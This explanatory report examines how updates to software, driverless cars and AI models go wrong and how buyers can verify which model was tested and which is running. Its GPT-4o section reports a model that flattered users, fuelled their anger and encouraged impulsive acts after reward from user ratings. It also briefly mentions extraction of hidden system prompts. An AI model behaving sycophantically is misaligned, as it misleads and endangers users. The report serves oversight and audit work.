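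CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the program itself, but this setting did not apply to rule files, which went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to repair those computers by hand, and getting 99% of the affected systems back online took about ten days. A deployer therefore needs to know how long its own recovery would take as well as how quickly the developer can withdraw an update.

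### A flattering update that users liked

A language model can get worse while still giving fluent answers, which makes the decline harder to notice than a crash. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several training changes that OpenAI combined in one model after each had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good answers during training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment.

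Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on stored questions, ran safety evaluations and asked experts to try it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The scores on stored questions generally looked good, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy.

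Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a kind of staged release, but a larger test would probably have produced the same wrong result, because people liked the behaviour that was at fault. The hospital could make a similar mistake by asking nurses which version of the language model they prefer. They might choose the one that writes shorter, tidier entries, even if it does so by leaving out uncertain symptoms.

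OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the release, while many users complained (VentureBeat, 2025). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users were exposed to the fault for up to five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

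OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so the company had not announced it in advance, and its release notes gave few details about what had changed. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A deployer could not have determined from the Model Spec whether the latest version behaved as OpenAI intended.

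Outsiders also struggled to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and compared them to look for the cause. But OpenAI had changed the instructions on Sunday to reduce the problem, which it attributed to training.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also planned an early test phase that users could opt into to give direct feedback.

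### Three faults in serving software

Answers can also get worse when the developer has not retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that ran its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Models | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
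| Out-of-place characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

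A weekly test could easily have missed the first fault in its early weeks. If the hospital had run 1,000 stored notes through the model, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Getting all eight wrong would have lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, chance alone can move the result of such a test by nearly two points in either direction. At the peak, up to 160 notes would have been affected, and the hospital would probably have noticed.

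A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most likely next word, because two parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could rank different words first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. Under certain conditions, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. A regression test for the original precision problem would probably have passed, because the engineers had fixed that problem.

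Anthropic had used benchmarks, spot checks and a staged release to small "canary" groups. The benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation in late August. When reports surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

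Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A hospital would want such rules for its patients' notes, but they make the developer rely more on the hospital to report errors. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* that it had found the causes.

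The faults affected customers of the same model differently depending on the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. The stray characters appeared on neither, so a test on Amazon's platform would have been poor evidence about Anthropic's own service. Pinning a model version would not have helped, because the faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

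### A recall for school buses

When a carmaker recalls a vehicle in the United States, it tells the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), what is wrong and how it will fix the problem. The remedy for a software fault is often an update that the vehicle downloads. The carmaker is then publicly claiming that a particular update corrects a particular fault, which other people can check on the road.

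*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes a fault that appeared after a software update to its driverless taxis. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

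Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo reported that the correction had passed validation, but did not describe the tests. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

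In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had an appropriate fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on 10 December. All 3,067 vehicles covered already had the new software, so the recall put the update on public record without changing the cars.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

The Austin school district in Texas could check the correction because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district reviewed its footage for Waymos only after a case in Atlanta, and its bus drivers had reported nothing.

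Waymo told the school district that software updates were in place as of 5 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that by 20 November the district had counted five violations since that date. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused. The violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because some cars may not have received them yet.

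Later violations are stronger evidence because every car had the correction by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district recorded them on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed the test.

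The January case had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The November correction may have worked as Waymo described, but it could not have prevented this mistake. Only an end-to-end test that included the remote staff could have revealed the danger.

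Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had counted nine violations since May 2025. The earliest came before the August release that Waymo blamed.

Austin's figures suggest that the cars improved. The district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, about three months into the school year. By early March it had issued 25 tickets (The Texas Tribune, 2026), or about six more in three and a half months. This fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement", although winter holidays also reduced the number of buses on the road.

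Calculating a violation rate requires knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo told CBS News only that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week nationwide. The comparison with human drivers also lacks this number. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting tickets. But the same software drives every Waymo, and the fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does. It could therefore have a lower violation rate than human drivers and still receive many more tickets than any one of them.

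Waymo also answered the criticism by saying that its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be true, but a system with a good average can still have a rare fault, so the figure is little evidence of how safely the vehicles behave around school buses.

NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's correction was adequate, almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after November 2025. In Austin's records, most violations came earlier, so NHTSA is probably also counting incidents from other places.

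Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. This is encouraging, but those eight months include the summer holidays, and Waymo gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation. NHTSA also has to assess software that keeps changing. Waymo has probably replaced the November 2025 version several times, so the current version may work well even if the original correction was inadequate.

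A developer can also limit where its product operates until a correction is ready. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026, according to NHTSA. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps. When it found that they might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving. Austin had asked for a similar restriction around school hours. Such limits reduce the company's business, but they protect people even if the first software correction fails.

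### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined about 1,000 crashes and reported, when it closed the investigation, that foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles. It accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a software update.

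Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Drivers had to switch on one part of the update and could easily switch it off, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024). Tesla had also released further updates that seemed to address the same problem but had left them out of the recall. This makes the remedy harder to judge, because a later improvement could come from an update outside the recall.

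*NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that by May 2024, NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes involving vehicles that had received the update. With so many cars on the road, this number does not show whether crashes had become more or less common. NHTSA's own tests are more informative. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. In this respect, the update apparently gave no added protection to a driver who covered the camera, although NHTSA may have found improvements under other conditions.

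According to Fortune (2024), NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 6 May asking for extensive information about how it had developed the update, particularly how it had used human behaviour to test it. An engineer can confirm on a test bench that a warning sounds, but needs real drivers to find out whether it makes them look at the road. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. His criticism and NHTSA's concerns were reasons to investigate the update but did not establish that it had failed.

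### A model withheld before release

A developer can also find a fault before releasing a model to customers. Suppose the hospital's language model has permission to summarise one patient's notes, and the developer's internal tests show that the next version sometimes opens or changes other patients' records. The developer can withhold that version until it has corrected the fault, while the hospital keeps using the old one.

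This would be an easier decision than OpenAI's in April 2025, when the company had only some testers' vague unease to weigh against good scores. But the developer would also have to run the new test on the version already in use, which might have the same fault. If the developer kept the results to itself, the hospital would not know to ask about them.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The public knows about the real incidents because people noticed the faults and published them. Anthropic said it does not usually share so much technical detail about its systems. Austin had video of Waymo's violations for weeks before anyone looked for them. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. It considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

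Some deployers have fewer ways than others to notice failures after an update. If a hospital's language model leaves a symptom out of a patient's record and the patient deteriorates, the staff may blame the illness. A nurse who finds the error may correct the record without telling the developer. Published incidents therefore mostly involve products with many users and failures that are easy to see or record.

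Incidents and recalls also can't show how often updates go wrong. OpenAI said that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch. A failure rate of one in five or six would be unreliable, because milder faults in the other updates may have gone unnoticed and the count leaves out changes to serving software. One product is also too small a sample to predict another developer's failures.

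To calculate how often problems follow updates, researchers would need a list of all updates, including the uneventful ones, and the same checks after each. A hospital that records every update it receives, and the software version with each error its staff find, can compare versions even when the developer publishes nothing.

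## Proving which model was tested and which is running

A hospital that records the software version with each error usually has to trust the developer about which version it was. The developer may have tested a different model from the one it names, and a third model may be answering the hospital's requests. The hospital can investigate which model is running by collecting answers and comparing them statistically. To confirm the developer's test result, it needs the developer to provide a cryptographic proof or a signed report from a secure processor.

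### Comparing two sets of answers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies run those models for paying customers. To save memory, these hosts may quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits, and this can change the model's answers. A customer can't detect quantisation just by asking the service and a downloaded copy the same question. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using 100 questions and two small models with the randomness switched off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

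Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers at once. They send the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a reference copy. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). The difference between the two sets is:

agreement within the reference + agreement within the service − 2 × agreement between them

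Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 20, and a reference answer agrees with a service answer at 15. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10, whereas it would be close to 0 if both sets came from the same model. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference that large, the tester concludes that the models differ.

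In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The median detection rate for quantised models and for models with a hidden watermark in their text was 77%.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. The test had a 1% risk of a false alarm for each service, so chance is very unlikely to explain most of the 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Only two of the companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers.

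All four of Perplexity's services failed, and one differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, which a change of settings could also cause, so the failures do not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. A failed test also does not mean that the answers are worse, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no company saw the results before publication.

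### Hidden substitutions and honest settings

A dishonest host can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that this saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with answers from the original, Gao's test did no better than chance once the quantised share fell to 20%. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. A hospital's own notes are harder to recognise if it mixes them with its daily requests. Asking the model what it is does not help much, because models can often give their family name but not their size or whether they have been compressed.

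An honest host can fail the test too. Hosts choose how random the answers are and which standing instructions to add, usually without documenting either, so *API-TAIL* argues against comparing a service with a single reference setup. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of substituted models and only 8% of small changes in randomness. It also flagged 61% of cases in which only the amount of reasoning had changed. A hospital may still want to know about such a change, because Kaplan's retrained model gave far more harmful medical answers with reasoning switched off.

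The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They audited three, covering 24 combinations of reseller and model. Eleven combinations failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

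Zhang and colleagues caution that an identity check based on answers supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and cannot show what the seller intended. They also do not extend the results to the other 14 services. A hospital that buys from a known company has less reason to worry, but it may not know where its integrator buys models.

### Watching a service cheaply

Running Gao's test every hour would cost a customer about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced this to 14 cents in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Their method uses the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next token, which some services return with the answer. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare the average of 24 hourly readings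 with the average of the next 24.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services, but could not confirm any. Two of the companies they asked declined to give details and two did not reply. The method works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace do.

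*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model then sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights usually makes the model give only one of them. The researchers found such prompts for about three quarters of 131 services. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

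Such monitoring detects only changes that happen after it starts, so it cannot show whether the first version monitored was the one the developer tested. It can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Chauvin and Lalanne's team sent about 15 requests a day to each service. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic initially misrouted 0.8% of requests, and 15 random requests a day would have missed it on almost nine days in ten.

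If the model is closed, the hospital has no downloaded copy to compare against. It can compare answers from its integrator's service with answers from the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did, or with answers it collected earlier.

### A cryptographic proof of a test score

A developer can prove a test result without revealing the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this for several kinds of model. For the hypothetical hospital's alarm model, it would work as follows:

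1. The developer puts the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different weights with the same one. By publishing it, the developer commits to those weights.
2. Software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that every correct run must satisfy. It also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
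3. The developer runs the model on the test patients' records.
4. For each record, the developer makes a zero-knowledge proof. This is a file showing that weights with the published fingerprint turn this input into this output, without disclosing the weights.
5. Anyone with the second key can check the proofs and calculate the score from the outputs and the patients' known outcomes.

The developer can also combine the proofs into one that confirms only the final score. This keeps the individual outputs secret, but it prevents anyone else from looking for groups of patients on whom the model does badly. A hospital with proof of an overall score of 80% could not check the score for patients whose heart medicine slows the pulse.

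The same fingerprint can help establish which model is running. The hospital keeps an answer it has received and later challenges the developer to prove that the committed model produced it. The hospital needs proofs for only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers come from another model, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The hospital has to choose which answers to challenge after it receives them, because a developer that knew in advance could use the committed model for only those answers.

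### What proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the time needed to prove one output. For the language model, one output is a single token.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1.1 million | 2.4 minutes | 16 GB |
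| Small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB |

If the alarm model were as simple as the random forest, proving its results for 10,000 patients would take about eight hours. Proving a 100-token entry by the small language model would take more than three days, unless the developer made the proofs in parallel. Checking each proof takes under three seconds, even for the language model.

*NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the tool South and colleagues used, also ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine, even with model layers much narrower than those of commercial language models. *NanoZK* instead proves the parts of each layer separately.

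Newer systems can handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Making a proof took six and a half minutes, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. The paper also proposes a much faster method, in which the developer discloses the values along a path through the model and shows that they match its commitment. But its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and they reveal some of the weights.

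*Sable* (2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters in 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take 15 to 24 seconds, and a test on 30,000 notes of that length would take five to eight days on one graphics processor. The developer in the earlier example could finish within the 14 days between updates. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though partly because it ran on a faster processor. Unlike zkLLM, it does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. *Sable* cites another new system, FlashProve, that keeps them secret and takes a similar amount of time for each parameter the model actually uses.

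Each new version of a model needs a new commitment to its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), making one took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. A developer could easily do this for every update, so most of the work is in repeating the test and proving its results.

These systems calculate with whole numbers, so the developer may have to round the model's weights and intermediate results. If the service rounds them differently, a proof can describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the hospital's answer. South and colleagues allow for small discrepancies, which is reasonable for a risk score. But in a generated note, a small numerical difference can change a word, and every later word depends on it. *Sable* avoids this mismatch by specifying every rounding step, which the service would then have to follow exactly.

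### Signed reports from secure processors

A hardware attestation is a report of which software a secure processor is running, signed by the processor rather than the developer. The processor runs the software in an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. The processor takes fingerprints of the software and signs them with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. A user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

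*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such processors for both testing and daily service. The developer sends its encrypted model to the secure area, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and scoring software. Neither party sees the other's material. The processor runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A public log stores this statement. When a hospital later sends a note to the model, a secure processor checks that the model's fingerprint matches the log and signs the model's answer.

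The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed Llama model of 8 billion parameters and ran three tests of 500 prompts each. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without this protection. If the nurses' notes needed entries of 200 tokens, testing 30,000 notes would take 38 days on the prototype and about eight hours on the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in its results imply about 48 times. The lower figure compares an unprotected central processor with the graphics processor.

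Most of this overhead comes from not using graphics processors, but newer graphics processors have their own secure areas. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on one and found that the protection reduced output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. For large language models, this protection currently adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof of every answer, but the hospital has to trust more people and equipment.

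This approach requires trusting the maker of the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, the company that also ran the cloud. It also requires someone to have examined the approved software, because a genuine signature doesn't make a badly written program safe. Researchers have broken secure areas in several ways, for example by inferring secrets from a processor's timing or memory use, interfering with the processor while it runs, or making two memory addresses refer to the same place. Once a weakness is known, users can stop accepting reports from the affected versions, but earlier reports may also be in doubt.

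Running the same test on hardware from several makers makes a false result harder to produce. It also gives an attacker more opportunities to steal the weights or the test questions, because breaking any one of the systems would be enough.

Secure areas may be too small for the full model, so the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues lets the developer test a compressed version and has the processor certify that it came from the full one. In their experiment, the compressed model got 51% of general knowledge questions right, compared with 59% for the uncompressed one, although a difference in how much text each could process may explain part of the gap. A hospital that receives a certified score therefore has to check whether it belongs to the model it will use or to a compressed version.

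### A genuine score from an unsuitable test

Epic could have proved cryptographically that its first sepsis model reached an AUC of at least 0.76 on Epic's own test data. The University of Michigan would still have measured 0.63 because it defined sepsis and its onset differently. The proof would have ruled out false reporting, which nobody had accused Epic of. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified result "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

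A developer can also run 20 tests and publish a valid proof of only the best result, or train the model on the test cases beforehand. The hospital can prevent both if the developer commits to the weights before the hospital selects the cases. The developer then cannot adapt the committed model to those cases, and the hospital knows how many tests it requested. If the hospital also sends the cases to a secure processor, as in *Attestable Audits*, the developer never sees them and cannot use them to train the next version.

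Neither method checks the model's inputs or the settings around it. If the integrator sends potassium values in the wrong unit, the developer can still prove that the right model ran, even though its risk score is based on incorrect numbers. The alarm threshold and the language model's standing instructions are not part of the weights, so changing them leaves a fingerprint of the weights unchanged. The hospital should ask for a commitment that includes these settings.

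Cryptographic proofs can also expose software faults that hardware attestations miss. A shortcut in Anthropic's serving software sometimes discarded the most likely next word. A secure processor would have correctly reported that it was running that software, but the report wouldn't have revealed the fault. A cryptographic proof could have revealed it, but only if the proof covered the choice of each word as well as the calculation of the probabilities.

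If a hospital retrains Epic's second model, the model's fingerprint changes, so a proof for Epic's original version no longer applies. The same is true after an update. The hospital can tell from the new fingerprint that it has a different model, even if the developer kept the old name. But adjusting one weight changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing them all, so the hospital can't use it to judge how much of the old evidence still holds.

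## Rules and audits for systems that change

A hospital can tell from a new fingerprint that its model has changed, but any requirement to test the new version has to come from elsewhere, such as a law or purchasing rule. Such laws and rules differ in who makes the safety claim, who checks it and in what setting, and which changes require a new check.

### Plans approved in advance

In the United States, the developer of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Applying each time would be slow for a developer that retrains a model several times a year. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The developer describes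 future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The developer can then make those changes without applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. An invented plan for the hospital's alarm model might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
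| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain the model once a year on newer records, with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | Data, training, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test on 5,000 patients from three hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if sensitivity is at least 80% and the false alarm rate at most 10% |
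| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Retraining may make the model miss patients whose medicine slows the pulse, so test them separately |

If the retrained model passes, the developer records the results and releases it. If it fails, the FDA recommends that the developer record the failure and keep the old version. If the developer lowers the alarm threshold, which the plan does not mention, it has to work out under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. If it makes a planned change but skips the agreed tests, it will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one is generally illegal.

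These rules would cover the alarm model only if it counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's judgement if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists kinds of changes that may qualify, including making the software compatible with a new scanner, retraining the model or altering its design, and slightly extending the intended use, for example to another group of patients.

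The FDA reviews the planned tests before anyone runs them. The developer then tests each new version itself, and the FDA does not normally see the results before release. If the developer later applies for a different change, the FDA wants a summary of the planned changes made so far but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Anyone relying on a new version therefore still depends on the developer's attestation. That attestation is better than most year 2000 certificates because the developer had to commit to the pass marks before it knew the results.

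The test patients should be independent of those used in training, and should generally come from different hospitals. This gives some protection against a model that works only where the developer built it, but it doesn't test the model at the buyer's hospital.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. A hospital that reads the label would then at least know that its old performance figures no longer apply.

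The guidance is not binding, and a developer can propose another approach that complies with the law. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another kind of model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

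*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

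The plan required evidence that the second version was less than ten percentage points worse than the first on each measure, and the second version passed easily. Its improvement over the first is less certain. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the published rates imply that the second version corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine.

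A margin of ten points is wide for a test that catches 41% of cases. An update that missed a few more patients than version 1 could still have passed, as long as the results ruled out a loss of ten points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the developer based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which was 31%. A smaller study of version 1 would have given a wider interval, so a developer that sets its margin this way is allowed a larger loss when it knows less about version 1.

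The plan also required the new version to meet the original study's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Fixed minimums like these limit how far small losses can add up over several updates.

The developer had not trained either version on the 300 patients, but it already knew how version 1 had performed on them. If it tests every later version on the same group, it may keep changes that suit those patients by chance. The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so testing on them can't detect a recent change in patients or scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer, acknowledge that they did not do a new external validation.

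Both versions detected only 12% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, a weakness that does not show in the averages. Adding forced vital capacity as an input did not help these patients, who have the early disease that is hardest to recognise on a scan.

### How much the public can see of a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, writes that 90% of the 43 plans reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The public record therefore lacked one or more of these items for at least 28% of the plans.

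Among the developers that reported how they would notify users, 70% planned to change the label or instructions, 33% to show messages in the software and 30% to write to customers directly. Some planned to use several methods. A hospital that gets only a revised label could easily miss an update, because nurses seldom reread the instructions for software they use every day.

These percentages are the share of plans that reported each part, so a vague protocol counts as much as an exact one. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* goes further and scores 34 radiology plans on eight points derived from the FDA's guidance. Public documents scored five on average, with a range from zero to eight. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance could fall before the developer would retrain the model.

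The full plans may be more specific, because the FDA sees confidential material that the summaries leave out. But a hospital has only the public summaries, and it could not tell from an entry such as "improve the algorithm" whether to expect a slightly adjusted threshold or an entirely new model.

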